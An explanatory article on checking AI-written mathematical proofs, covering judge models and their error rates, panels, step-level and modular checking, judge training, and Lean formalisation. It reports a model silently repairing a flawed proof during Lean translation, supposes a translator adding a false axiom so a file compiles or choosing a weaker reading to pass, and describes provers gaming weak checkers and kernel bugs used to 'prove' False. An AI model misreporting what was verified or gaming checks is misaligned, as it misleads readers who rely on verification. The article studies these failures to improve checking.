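A step checker can pass every step of a proof that reaches the wrong conclusion. In First Proof's second batch, for example, one system proved a weaker theorem than the one required. Catching this error requires comparing the whole proof with the problem. A judge model reads both and returns a mark or a verdict, usually with reasons.

Anyone who uses a judge has to choose a model and decide whether to give it a reference solution and a marking scheme. They also have to decide how many verdicts to collect, and whether the judge should read the proof whole or in parts.

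### The model and the marking scheme

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the model and the extra documents matter. Its test set, ProofBench, contains 435 proofs that o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 wrote for 145 problems from six major contests. Five experts shared the marking, on a scale from 0 to 7. When more than one expert marked the same proof, their marks were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time.

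Six models then marked the proofs using different supporting documents. The table shows how many points, on average, each judge's marks differed from the experts' marks.

| Judge | Neither document | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
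| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

The marking scheme helped every judge more than the reference solution did. With neither document, o3 gave 0.9 points too many on average and GPT-4o gave 2.6 too many. With both, o3's average score was almost exactly right. The inflation was worst for bad proofs. Without the documents, o3 gave an average of 1.7 points too many to proofs that deserved between 0 and 2, probably because it misjudged how much of the problem they had solved.

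The seven-point scheme for the running solution can help a judge notice the gap in S4. It reserves three points for showing which candidate satisfies the original equation, so the judge has to look for that argument, which S4 does not supply. Without the scheme, a judge may see a correct answer below three correct lines of algebra and award full marks.

The scheme also has to match the one the experts used. When Ma and colleagues replaced it with a newly generated scheme, o3's accuracy fell, although the experts had not followed the original rigidly. Some of the benefit may therefore come from telling the judge the experts' conventions. Research problems rarely come with either document, so the results for judges given neither are the better guide for such problems.

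A user who needs only a pass or a fail may not need an expensive model. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) found that cheap judges were as accurate as leading ones at this task when they had a reference solution, which leaves the judge less to work out.

It may also be wise to avoid a judge from the same family as the model that wrote the proof. In Ma and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave its own proofs 1.4 points too many, but marked o3's proofs almost fairly on average. However, o3 marked its own proofs slightly too low, and a later study of university mathematics found almost no favouritism within families.

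### How many flawed proofs pass

That later study, *QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026), covers 272 problems at advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Five models wrote more than 1,300 proofs, and 48 experts spent over 1,000 hours marking them on a scale from 0 to 1. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9. Seven judge models then marked the same proofs.

The experts passed 67.7% of the proofs. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2%, including 74.8% of those the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate was the closest to the experts', at 72.2%, but it passed 39.6% of the flawed proofs and failed 12.3% of the good ones. These mistakes partly offset each other in the overall rate, to which good proofs contributed 0.877 × 67.7 = 59.4 percentage points and flawed proofs contributed 0.396 × 32.3 = 12.8. GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest judge overall, still passed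 38.0% of the flawed proofs.

The size and direction of the bias depended on the field. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct something new, Llama 4 Maverick's marks were too high by 0.36 on average and Qwen 2.5 Max's by 0.30. In complex analysis, Grok 4's marks were too low by 0.15 and DeepSeek-V3's by 0.14, apparently because both models penalised omitted steps that experts take for granted. Subtracting a fixed amount from a judge's marks would therefore not correct them.

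Gonzalez and colleagues also had the judges mark under two standards of rigour. The expert standard allowed proofs to omit steps that a specialist would find obvious, while the course standard penalised advanced theorems used without derivation. GPT-5.2 Pro's marks correlated with the experts' marks at 0.69 under the expert standard and 0.67 under the course standard. The experts had used only the expert standard, so the correlation would probably have fallen further if the model had really applied the course standard, which suggests that a judge told to be strict may not enforce a particular rule.

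Presentation had a small effect on some judges. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen 2.5 Max tended to give higher marks to proofs with more mathematical typesetting code (correlations of about 0.16), but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

Newer judges still pass many flawed proofs. For AdvancedMathBench, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 888 proofs of university-level problems, some as hard as doctoral qualifying exams. Experts read each flawed proof to the end, because a harmless slip in notation may come before the error that ruins the argument. They then separated fatal errors from those that a small correction could fix.

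| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected for sound reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest reasoning setting | 78.9% | 26.7% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 29.4% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 51.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 61.3% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 62.1% | 35.0% |

The last column counts a rejection only if the judge's criticism matched the experts' analysis. GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of the invalid proofs but gave sound reasons for only 55.1% of them. In the other rejections, its criticism was wrong or incomplete, so an author could not have relied on it to repair the proof. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept proofs on which a smaller judge had given inconsistent verdicts, so false acceptance is probably rarer on ordinary proofs.

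In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) instead planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USA olympiad. They measured agreement between graders with a score that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for no better than chance. The score weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a four-point difference counts sixteen times as much as a one-point difference. Two experts scored 0.76 with each other. No judge reached 0.70, even with a reference solution and a marking scheme, and the best judge without them scored 0.53. The test has only 48 solutions to six problems, so small differences between judges mean little.

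### What an acceptance is worth

A reader who sees that a judge has accepted a proof wants to know how likely the proof is to be right. This depends on the judge's error rates and on how many of the submitted proofs are right. Let p be the share of proofs that are right, a the share of right proofs that the judge accepts, and b the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Among the accepted proofs, the share that are right is

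pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Suppose 300 of 1,000 proofs are right, and a judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 25% of the wrong ones. It accepts 285 right proofs and 175 wrong ones, so only 285/460, or 62%, of the accepted proofs are right.

The same judge's acceptances are much more reliable when most proofs are right. If 900 of the 1,000 are right, it accepts 855 right proofs and 25 wrong ones, so 97% of the accepted proofs are right. If only 50 are right, that share falls to 17%. An acceptance is therefore much weaker evidence for a claimed solution to a famous open problem, where most attempts fail, than for a solution to a routine exercise.

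If 30% of the proofs were right, then at the error rates Kong and colleagues measured, 56% of the proofs GPT-5.5 accepted would be right, compared with about 40% of those Claude Opus 4.8 accepted. In QEDBench, about two thirds of the proofs were good. DeepSeek-V3 passed nearly 40% of the flawed ones, but 82% of the proofs it passed were still good.

One remedy is to accept a proof only if several judges all accept it. If three judges with the original error rates make mistakes independently, all three accept a correct proof with probability 0.95³ = 0.857 and a wrong one with probability 0.25³ = 0.016. Out of 300 correct and 700 wrong proofs, they accept about 257 correct and 11 wrong, so 96% of the accepted proofs are correct. But they reject about 43 correct proofs, compared with 15 for a single judge.

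The gain is much smaller if the judges tend to miss the same errors. Suppose that 15% of the wrong proofs contain an error that every judge misses. Each judge still accepts 25% of all wrong proofs, and its other mistakes are independent. Three judges now accept about 106 wrong proofs, and only 71% of the accepted proofs are right. With ten judges, the share falls to 63%, because the additional judges reject more right proofs but none of the 105 wrong proofs whose errors every judge misses. If the judges always gave the same verdict, even on right proofs, the share would stay at 62% for any number of judges.

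### Collecting several verdicts

The simplest way to get several verdicts is to run one judge repeatedly. ProofGrader, the judge that Ma and colleagues recommend, gives o3 a reference solution and a marking scheme, runs it five times and takes the median mark. Taking the median reduced the average difference from the experts' marks only slightly, from 0.98 points for a single run to 0.93. As with votes on answers, repetition does not remove a mistake that o3 makes every time.

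ProofGrader was much better at choosing among proofs than a version of o3 that marked each proof only as correct or incorrect. Both chose from 16 attempts at each of 29 problems. Experts gave ProofGrader's choices an average of 4.14 points out of 7, and o3's choices 2.48. Perfect choices would have averaged 4.62. A judge that gives only two verdicts cannot rank proofs that receive the same verdict.

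Changing the instructions between runs can give more varied verdicts. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on olympiad proofs. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. Scores ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B, a small downloadable model, to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models accepted flawed proofs more often and were less likely to give the same verdict twice on the same proof.

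Many of these false acceptances happened because the judge either repeated the faulty reasoning and then approved it, or supplied a missing argument itself and gave the proof credit for it. One instruction makes use of the second habit by having the judge repair the proof, then reject it if the repair was substantial. For S4, the judge would have to replace the larger-root rule with a test of both candidates, which would expose the error.

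With 12 such instructions, gpt-oss-120b found 137 of 140 known errors, compared with 108 for the strictest single instruction. But the 12 instructions also led it to reject many correct proofs. Naik and colleagues therefore built a separate panel that runs one general instruction five times and seven specialised ones once each, and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are favourable. On one test set, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%.

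Judges with different training can also catch one another's mistakes. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a system built on Nemotron 3 Ultra, a downloadable model from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They had three versions of the model judge 300 proofs: the general version, one trained on written examples of proofs and verdicts, and one trained by reinforcement learning to write proofs. Each version judged every proof eight times.

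| Judges | Favourable verdicts required | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained version | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Example-trained version | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Both trained versions | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Both trained versions | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| Both trained versions | 12 of 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

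The example-trained version accepted eight wrong proofs on its own, and the reinforcement-trained version rejected six of them. Together they rarely accept a wrong proof, but they reject four out of five right ones. This would suit a system that can keep revising its proofs much better than a teacher marking students' work, because a false rejection only delays the system, while a false acceptance ends its search.

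A jury of three other models decided which of these proofs were right, so any mistakes it made affect the rates. The jury gave full marks to 23 of the 25 proofs the panel accepted, 6 out of 7 to one with a small formal fault, and 0 to one whose claimed optimum is wrong, as an explicit counterexample shows. Each of the three versions had given each of these two imperfect proofs eight perfect verdicts, so the false result received 24 perfect verdicts out of 24.

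Requiring agreement also makes a panel vulnerable to software faults. Xu, Zheng and Han (2026), in *VIVA LA VIDA*, built a system to work on an open problem about how much of an exchange of messages an adversary can erase before communication fails. Three judges, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all had to approve a proof. In 10 of the 12 checks, the Claude judge returned an error or output that the software could not read. The software stored each of these as a rejection, so the panel could not have accepted even a perfect proof in those checks. These looked like ordinary rejections to the operators.

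The software should have recorded "no verdict" separately and warned its operators. Removing the requirement for agreement would not have been a good fix. Gemini approved three attempts that GPT-5.4 rejected, each claiming to solve the open problem, so with Gemini as the only judge, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert examined the disputed proofs, and 12 checks are too few to estimate how often such disagreements occur.

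### Checking a proof in parts

A false claim in a long proof can go unnoticed among many plausible ones. To prevent this, *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) has a model expand each step into a more detailed argument and list which facts come from the proof itself, which come from outside sources and which are routine. Every outside result needs its own proof or a precise citation, and the model must confirm that the result applies.

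Each step starts as "open". It becomes "verified" only if the model can complete the detailed argument, and "flawed" only if the model can point to a definite fault, such as a false statement or a misapplied theorem. The model rechecks any supposed fault in case it is only a quibble about wording. The system accepts the proof if every step becomes verified. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw or makes no progress in five consecutive attempts.

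Sun tested the method on 21 proofs of problems from First Proof's first batch. It rejected all 10 invalid proofs and accepted 8 of the 11 valid ones. A judge that read the whole proof at once got about 16 of the 21 right on average. A simpler method, in which the judge checked one sentence at a time without the strict rules about sources, also got 18 right, accepting 9 valid proofs and 1 invalid one.

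The three false rejections involved unstated conventions. One valid proof divided by the diagonal entries of a matrix that the problem described only as positive semidefinite. Such a matrix can have zeros on its diagonal, but specialists assume the entries are positive. A strict checker that does not know this convention will treat the division as an error.

Ten rejections out of ten do not establish a low error rate, since a method that accepted 26% of invalid proofs would still reject ten in a row about one time in 20 (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). The problems and discussions of their solutions were also online. Sun discarded runs whose records mentioned First Proof, but could not rule out that the models had seen the material in training. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when Sun asked it only to find any flaws or nontrivial gaps, which may reflect this exposure.

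Pseudo-formalisation divides a proof into larger blocks. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) have a model rewrite the proof as modules in ordinary language. Each module contains its premises, its conclusion, an argument from the premises to the conclusion, and a list of the other modules it relies on. These references may not form a cycle, which rules out circular arguments.

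A judge then checks each module separately, assuming that the modules it relies on are correct. Another call to the model decides which reported faults matter. In the running example, the last module would have the premise that any solution is 1 or 6, the conclusion that 6 is the only solution, and the argument that the larger root is always valid. Nothing in the premise would support that argument.

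In one real case, a solution to an olympiad problem proved that a set could not contain both a number d and its negative. A later lemma treated this as proof that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first statement but not the second. The judge found the error once the rewrite had placed the two statements side by side.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on research mathematics using 16 solutions from First Proof's second batch, 13 flawed and 3 correct. The referees' reports identified 24 errors. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, one run of the method found 66% of these errors, compared with 54% when the same model read the original proofs directly. About 77% of the method's objections matched a known error, compared with 76% for the direct reading. With further runs, the method found 71% of the errors.

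With only 24 errors in the test set, the difference between 54% and 66% is about three errors. The test set leaves out solutions on which the referees disagreed, which are probably harder to judge. It also has only three correct proofs, too few to measure how often a method rejects a correct proof. A second test used 100 mathematics preprints whose authors later disclosed errors. Pseudo-formalisation again found more errors than a direct reading, but with the smaller GPT-5.4 mini as the judge, both methods missed roughly 40% of the known errors even after eight runs.

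Rewriting a proof as separate modules may change the argument or hide a mistake by repairing it, so a model can compare the rewrite with the original and correct any differences. The modules may also all be correct but together prove the wrong statement. For the First Proof test, Barkallah and colleagues therefore added a separate check that the theorem in the rewrite matches the original problem.

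Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) found in *Ramanujan Challenge Results* that a more elaborate procedure does not always improve a judge. The challenge drew 228 submissions on research problems in number theory, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of supporting code. In their procedure, a model summarises the written proof and the code separately, lists the faults in each, and looks for conflicts between the two summaries. A judge then gives its verdict.

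With three judge models, the procedure reduced false acceptances of written proofs from 7.1% to 4.9% of all verdicts. But the judges also rejected more correct proofs, and their agreement with the experts fell from 66.2% to 63.3%. Agreement on the code rose from 54.2% to 63.3%. The experts had also read AI-generated summaries, which may have made their verdicts less independent. These false acceptance rates are much lower than those from QEDBench and AdvancedMathBench, partly because they are shares of all verdicts rather than of verdicts on flawed proofs.

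### Using a judge in training

Developers also train proof-writing models with a judge's mark in place of the step scores. When the judge fails to catch a wrong proof, training rewards the model for writing it.

The judge may need training, and rewarding it only for the right verdict is not enough, because a judge that rejects a flawed proof for an imaginary reason earns the same reward as one that finds the real flaw. DeepSeekMath-V2, a system published in 2025, addresses this by also checking the judge's criticisms. Moshkov and colleagues describe it as having one model to write proofs, one to judge them and a third, called a meta-verifier, to assess the judgements. If the judge objected to S1 in the running solution, its verdict that the solution is flawed would be correct, but the meta-verifier should reject the objection as false. The extra check requires more computing and relies on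 another model that can make mistakes.

Kong and colleagues used a similar check to train a judge for AdvancedMathBench. They collected about 2,000 expert analyses of proofs, and a meta-verifier rewarded the judge for agreeing with the experts' reasons as well as their verdicts. Most of the selected proofs were flawed, which could have taught the judge to reject almost everything, so the researchers had models repair flawed proofs and added about 1,200 of the repaired versions as correct examples. In use, the judge reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if all eight verdicts are favourable. On held-out proofs, it scored 82.1 out of 100 on a measure that combines its accuracy on valid and invalid proofs, well above GPT-5.5. However, the repeated readings require more computation, and errors by the strong models that checked the repaired proofs may have entered the training data.

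The Nemotron recipe trains both kinds of skill. For the example-trained version, Moshkov and colleagues assembled about 415,000 examples. More than half are judgements of proofs, and another 52,000 are assessments of such judgements. For the version trained by reinforcement learning, they adapted the reward from DeepSeekMath-V2. They dropped the part that depends on how well a model assesses its own proof and rewarded only the proof.

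The jury of models graded each version on 30 development problems worth 210 points. The general version scored 162, the example-trained version 165 and the reinforcement-trained version 180. A system that combined all three scored 188. This combined system then attempted the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, writing hundreds of proofs for each problem, judging them and revising the most promising. Official graders gave it 30 points out of 42, enough for a gold medal.

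Both the system's own judges and the separate jury overestimated that result, putting the total at about 32, because they gave too much credit to the proofs of problems 3 and 6, which the official graders awarded one point each. The two sets of judges came from different developers, so their making the same mistake suggests a common weakness. The run used about 4,800 hours of computing on advanced graphics chips and generated 2.3 billion tokens.

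Prover-verifier games, which researchers applied to language models' written solutions in 2024, aim to make the proofs themselves easier to check. Barkallah and colleagues describe the central idea as training a prover, the model that writes the solution, to produce work that a weaker model can verify. Researchers hope people will also find such solutions easier to follow. In the running example, a prover might learn to substitute both candidates, a test that even a weak checker can repeat.

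But a weak checker may also accept S4, which is short and sounds like a theorem. The game would then reward the false rule as much as the substitution. One way to counter this is to train a second prover to write wrong solutions that the checker accepts, and then train the checker to reject them. Even if this works, the main prover may become worse at solving hard problems, since it has to avoid correct arguments that the checker can't follow.

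## Translating a solution into a proof a computer can check

A judge model can approve a false step, even when pseudo-formalisation has split the proof into smaller pieces. A proof assistant is a program that replaces the judge with fixed rules and accepts a proof only if every inference follows them. The argument first has to be translated into the program's language, a process called formalisation, or autoformalisation when an AI system does it.

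Most mathematicians who formalise their work use a proof assistant called Lean. Its mathematical library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). A proof in Lean can cite any of these theorems instead of proving it again.

### A statement and a proof in Lean

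The running example, √(x + 3) = x − 3, can be written in Lean like this:

```
import Mathlib

theorem only_six (x : ℝ) : Real.sqrt (x + 3) = x - 3 ↔ x = 6 := by
  constructor
  · intro h
    have sign : 0 ≤ x - 3 := by
      rw [← h]; exact Real.sqrt_nonneg (x + 3)
    have square : (x - 3) ^ 2 = x + 3 := by
      rw [← h]; exact Real.sq_sqrt (by linarith)
    nlinarith
  · intro h
    rw [h, (show (6 : ℝ) + 3 = 3 ^ 2 by norm_num),
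      Real.sqrt_sq (by norm_num : (0 : ℝ) ≤ 3)]
    norm_num
```

The first line loads Mathlib. The line beginning with `theorem` contains the statement that, for every real number x, the equation holds if and only if x = 6. Everything after the `:=` on that line is the proof. Its first half assumes the equation and derives x = 6, and its second half substitutes 6 into the equation.

The first half proves that x − 3 is not negative, because it equals a square root, and that (x − 3)² = x + 3. It then calls `nlinarith`, one of Lean's tactics, which are small programs that search for a proof so that the author doesn't have to write out every inference. `nlinarith` assumes the claim is false, multiplies known equations and inequalities together, and looks for a contradiction.

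For example, the squared equation gives (x − 3)(x − 6) = −2(x − 6). If x were greater than 6, the left side would be positive and the right side negative. If x were at least 3 but less than 6, the left side would be zero or negative and the right side positive. This leaves only x = 6, without a separate step to consider x = 1.

Lean does not rely on the tactics being correct. Each one produces a full proof in a very basic form, and a small part of Lean called the kernel does the final check. In Lean's logic, a proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q, and the kernel checks that every function receives the kind of input it requires. If a faulty tactic produced an invalid proof, the kernel should reject it.

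### What acceptance guarantees

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms in use, whether a person or a language model wrote the proof. This assumes that the kernel and the computer running it work correctly. The guarantee covers only the statement in the file, which may not be what the author meant.

Mathlib's proofs use at most three axioms. The first makes two statements equal if each implies the other, the second is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third lets related objects be treated as equal. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a logic like Lean's, and a version of that logic back into set theory with extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in Lean's axioms would therefore probably mean something was wrong with set theory too.

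Bugs in the kernel are a more practical worry. In the summer of 2026, Lean's developers fixed one that let the kernel accept a proof of False, a statement that is never true. Any statement follows from False, so someone could have used the bug to "prove" anything. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that the kernel failed to check some of the arguments in certain definitions. Lean's front end, which processes ordinary code, does check them, so an attacker had to send a definition straight to the kernel. The developers pushed a fix within an hour of the report. But a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent kernel, had also accepted a repository on the Collatz conjecture that used the bug.

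In September, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), by the security company Trail of Bits, showed another bug in Lean. The bug made Lean display a very short "proof" of the theorem as checked, and it affected every stable version up to 4.33.1.

### From a written solution to a certificate

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, sets out four questions to ask about Lean code, especially if an AI system wrote it. Does the formal statement match the one in the paper? Does the code compile? Does it prove that statement? And does it exploit a bug in the kernel? A careful procedure answers all four:

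1. Formalise the statement in a separate file that imports only trusted definitions, preferably before anyone writes the proof.

2. Ask a person who knows both Lean and the subject to confirm that the statement says what the author meant. This includes reading every definition that it uses and Mathlib does not already contain.

3. Formalise the proof. A model can do this without supervision, because a bad proof should not pass the later steps.

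4. Compile the code in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it cannot damage other files. Large proofs need large machines. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory on Anthropic's 13 million lines for Fermat's Last Theorem, so the company lent him access to one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

5. Look for placeholders and added axioms. Writing `sorry` in place of a proof lets a file compile with a gap in it. The command `#print axioms` lists everything that a theorem assumes, including any use of `sorry`.

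6. Compare the theorem that the code proves with the statement from the first step. A long file can change a definition so that the theorem looks right but means something else.

7. Run a second kernel, written independently, on the finished proof.

A translator that could not prove S4, the false line "The larger root is always the valid one", might add it as an axiom, and the file would compile. But the axiom implies that 6 is a solution of the twin equation, √(x + 3) = 3 − x, and therefore that 3 = −3. Every statement follows from that contradiction, so the certificate would be no evidence that the solution is correct. The fifth step would catch this, because `#print axioms` would list the rule beside the standard axioms.

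For the sixth step, Lean's developers provide a program called Comparator. The person checking the proof writes a "challenge" file with the intended statement and a placeholder for the proof, and the other party supplies a "solution" file with the same statement and a real proof. According to the *Comparator* documentation, the program builds both files in a sandbox and exports them in a basic form. It confirms that every definition used in the statement is the same in both, checks the axioms against a permitted list and runs the kernel on the solution. It can also run nanoda, and a false proof would then have to pass both kernels.

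These guarantees hold only if the user controls the challenge file and everything it imports, and has not compiled the solution beforehand, since compiling it could have run hostile code that altered the challenge. Comparator cannot check whether the challenge matches what its author meant.

### When the formal statement is wrong

Buzzard gives an example of a mistranslation that compiles. The code defines Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. The intended theorem concerns positive numbers, but natural numbers in Lean include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample to the claim in the code.

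Trying to prove the statement would expose this mistake, because a false statement has no proof. A mistranslation that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the running solution had stopped at S3, with the wrong answer "x = 1 or x = 6", and a model had translated it as "for every real x, if √(x + 3) = x − 3, then x = 1 or x = 6". The translation looks faithful and Lean would accept a proof of it, but like S1 to S3, it leaves open whether both numbers are solutions. Changing "if" to "if and only if" makes the statement match the answer, but also makes it false, because 1 is not a solution.

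Questions that leave something for the solver to fill in are easy to exploit. The documentation for Comparator describes a challenge meant to determine whether the Riemann hypothesis is true or false, which asks the solver for a statement equivalent to it. Lean would accept the Riemann hypothesis itself, since every statement is equivalent to itself, but this answer doesn't show whether the hypothesis is true. The documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, of any answer that fills in a definition.

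Even experts find a statement hard to check if it depends on long definitions. Buzzard notes that a proposed Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines beyond Mathlib. In November 2026, the company Axiom Math formalised the classification of finite simple groups, the building blocks of all finite groups. The definitions behind that statement take about 5,600 lines. Many describe the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no general family, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions carefully.

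Buzzard considers the proof itself the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right. A wrong definition of one sporadic group would usually leave the real group off the list, making the theorem false and impossible to prove. But the proof would not rule out a definition so broad that it covered groups not on the real list.

### A certificate for the theorem, not the explanation

Suppose a user asks a model to translate the running solution into Lean code that compiles. The model might return the proof given earlier, which establishes x = 6 without using the larger-root rule. The proof would be valid and the answer right, but S4 would still be false. A reader told that the solution "has been checked in Lean" could easily think Lean had checked S4.

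Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that GPT-6 Astra can correct a flawed proof while translating it into Lean. They gave the model a correct theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, with an incorrect proof. The proof factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and relies on both factors being non-negative. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1), and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the model used the correct factors without mentioning the change and returned a valid proof of the theorem.

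In another test, the model received a correct proof that rewrites a matrix in a simpler basis. The Lean version skipped the change of basis and used a different argument, so it was not evidence that the written proof was correct.

Checking an explanation in Lean requires translating each of its claims into a separate statement. S1 to S3 would pass this check, but whether S4 would pass depends on what "always" means. If S4 is about all square-root equations, it is false, and Lean could verify the twin equation as a counterexample. If S4 is only about equations of the form √(x + a) = x − c with a + c positive, it is true, and Lean would accept a proof. A model trying to produce a version that compiles would have good reason to choose the second reading, and the reader might never learn that S4 could also be read the first way.

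Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can always resolve such ambiguities. They rank the problem as harder than the halting problem, the task of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no program can solve in every case. Their result concerns mathematical writing in general, so a person may still be able to settle what a particular sentence means, for instance by asking the author.

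The same mismatch occurs in research. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that a smooth solution of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can develop a singularity in finite time. It published a paper along with Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of a function using four further derivatives of another function, but Bastounis and colleagues found that the corresponding Lean theorem uses five. A bound that needs fewer derivatives is a stronger claim, so the Lean code does not establish the lemma as written. Elsewhere, the paper and the code prove different bounds by different arguments.

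None of this makes the written Navier–Stokes proof wrong, and Bastounis and colleagues don't say it is. The Lean code proves the theorem it states. But a mathematician who wants to reuse one of the paper's lemmas should check that lemma in the code or ask an expert to read its proof.

### How well models write formal proofs

Models improved quickly at this work in 2026. In March, the best model scored 33.5% on FormalProofBench, a test in which models write proofs that Lean must accept. In May, *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that its best system had resolved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, for a few hundred dollars per problem, and had proved 44 of 492 conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences. A much simpler system, in which a model wrote proofs and Lean checked them in turn, solved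 the same Erdős problems but cost more on the hardest ones.

The success rates, 2.5% and 8.9%, can't be compared with 33.5%, because test problems have known solutions, while some open conjectures may be false. Failed attempts cost money, but Lean rejects them, so a user of the simpler system doesn't have to worry about how often the model fails, provided the formal statement is right.

Translating known proofs advanced even faster. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years and is about 500,000 lines long, according to Hales. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that a group of AI agents had formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. According to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, the company could do it in 30 hours by November 9, about nine times as fast.

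The agents needed a written proof to work from. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that they followed a 1995 account of Wiles and Taylor's original argument. Buzzard had been formalising a more modern proof by hand.

Early translations were less reliable. In May 2026, a Meta project formalised large parts of 26 textbooks. Hales lists it among the field's milestones, but Quanta Magazine describes its output as riddled with errors. Independent experts were satisfied with Axiom's formalisations in November, which included the classification of finite simple groups. In the process, Axiom found 96 errors in 47 published papers, all minor and correctable. Another team formalised Helfgott's proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, an argument of more than 500 pages with a history of corrections.

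Mathematicians can now use these tools on their own papers. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives instructions for anyone with a subscription to a leading AI model. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support large-scale formalisation but warn that hurried work would at best be a waste and would more likely do lasting damage.

### OpenAI's release of October 2026

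Saying that a release "comes with Lean code" can leave out how much of it has been formalized. On October 6, for example, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. It said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that the average result had used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and that it would add more formal proofs over time.

Counts of the formal proofs vary, partly because some people count problems and others count papers. On October 10, Leech and colleagues reported formal proofs for 42% of the 372 problems, but added that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, Quanta Magazine put the share with formal proofs at about a third. In the most detailed count, posted on November 12, Buzzard reported that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code and that, of 290 theorems with code, around 38 had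 code that did not even state the paper's main theorem. The code for the other 252 or so did state it, but for many of those, nobody had yet run all the checks.

OpenAI had not claimed that the Lean code always covered a paper's main theorem. For example, one paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but Xena notes that the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4. The corollary is an impressive result in itself, but the code does not verify the proof of the conjecture.

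A match is much easier to confirm when the statement is short and uses familiar definitions. One paper in the release proves that the Riemann zeta function, which encodes the distribution of prime numbers, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of this result is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake or a trick.

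The three withdrawals came less than a day after the release, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Buzzard attributes them to a sign error, and in mid-November he still counted three withdrawals.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. This is weak evidence that formal proofs prevent such errors. If 45% of papers had code and the errors were unrelated to it, three randomly chosen papers would all lack code about one time in six (0.55³ ≈ 0.17). The evidence would be even weaker if a single sign error caused all three withdrawals.

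The papers without formal proofs need the same scrutiny as any others. OpenAI warned in its notes, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that some of these results "could have issues". Errors could also spread between papers. A 62-page proof about which equations have solutions in fractions depends on two new results from the same release, and Leech and colleagues described both as unconfirmed.

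### The Riemann hypothesis

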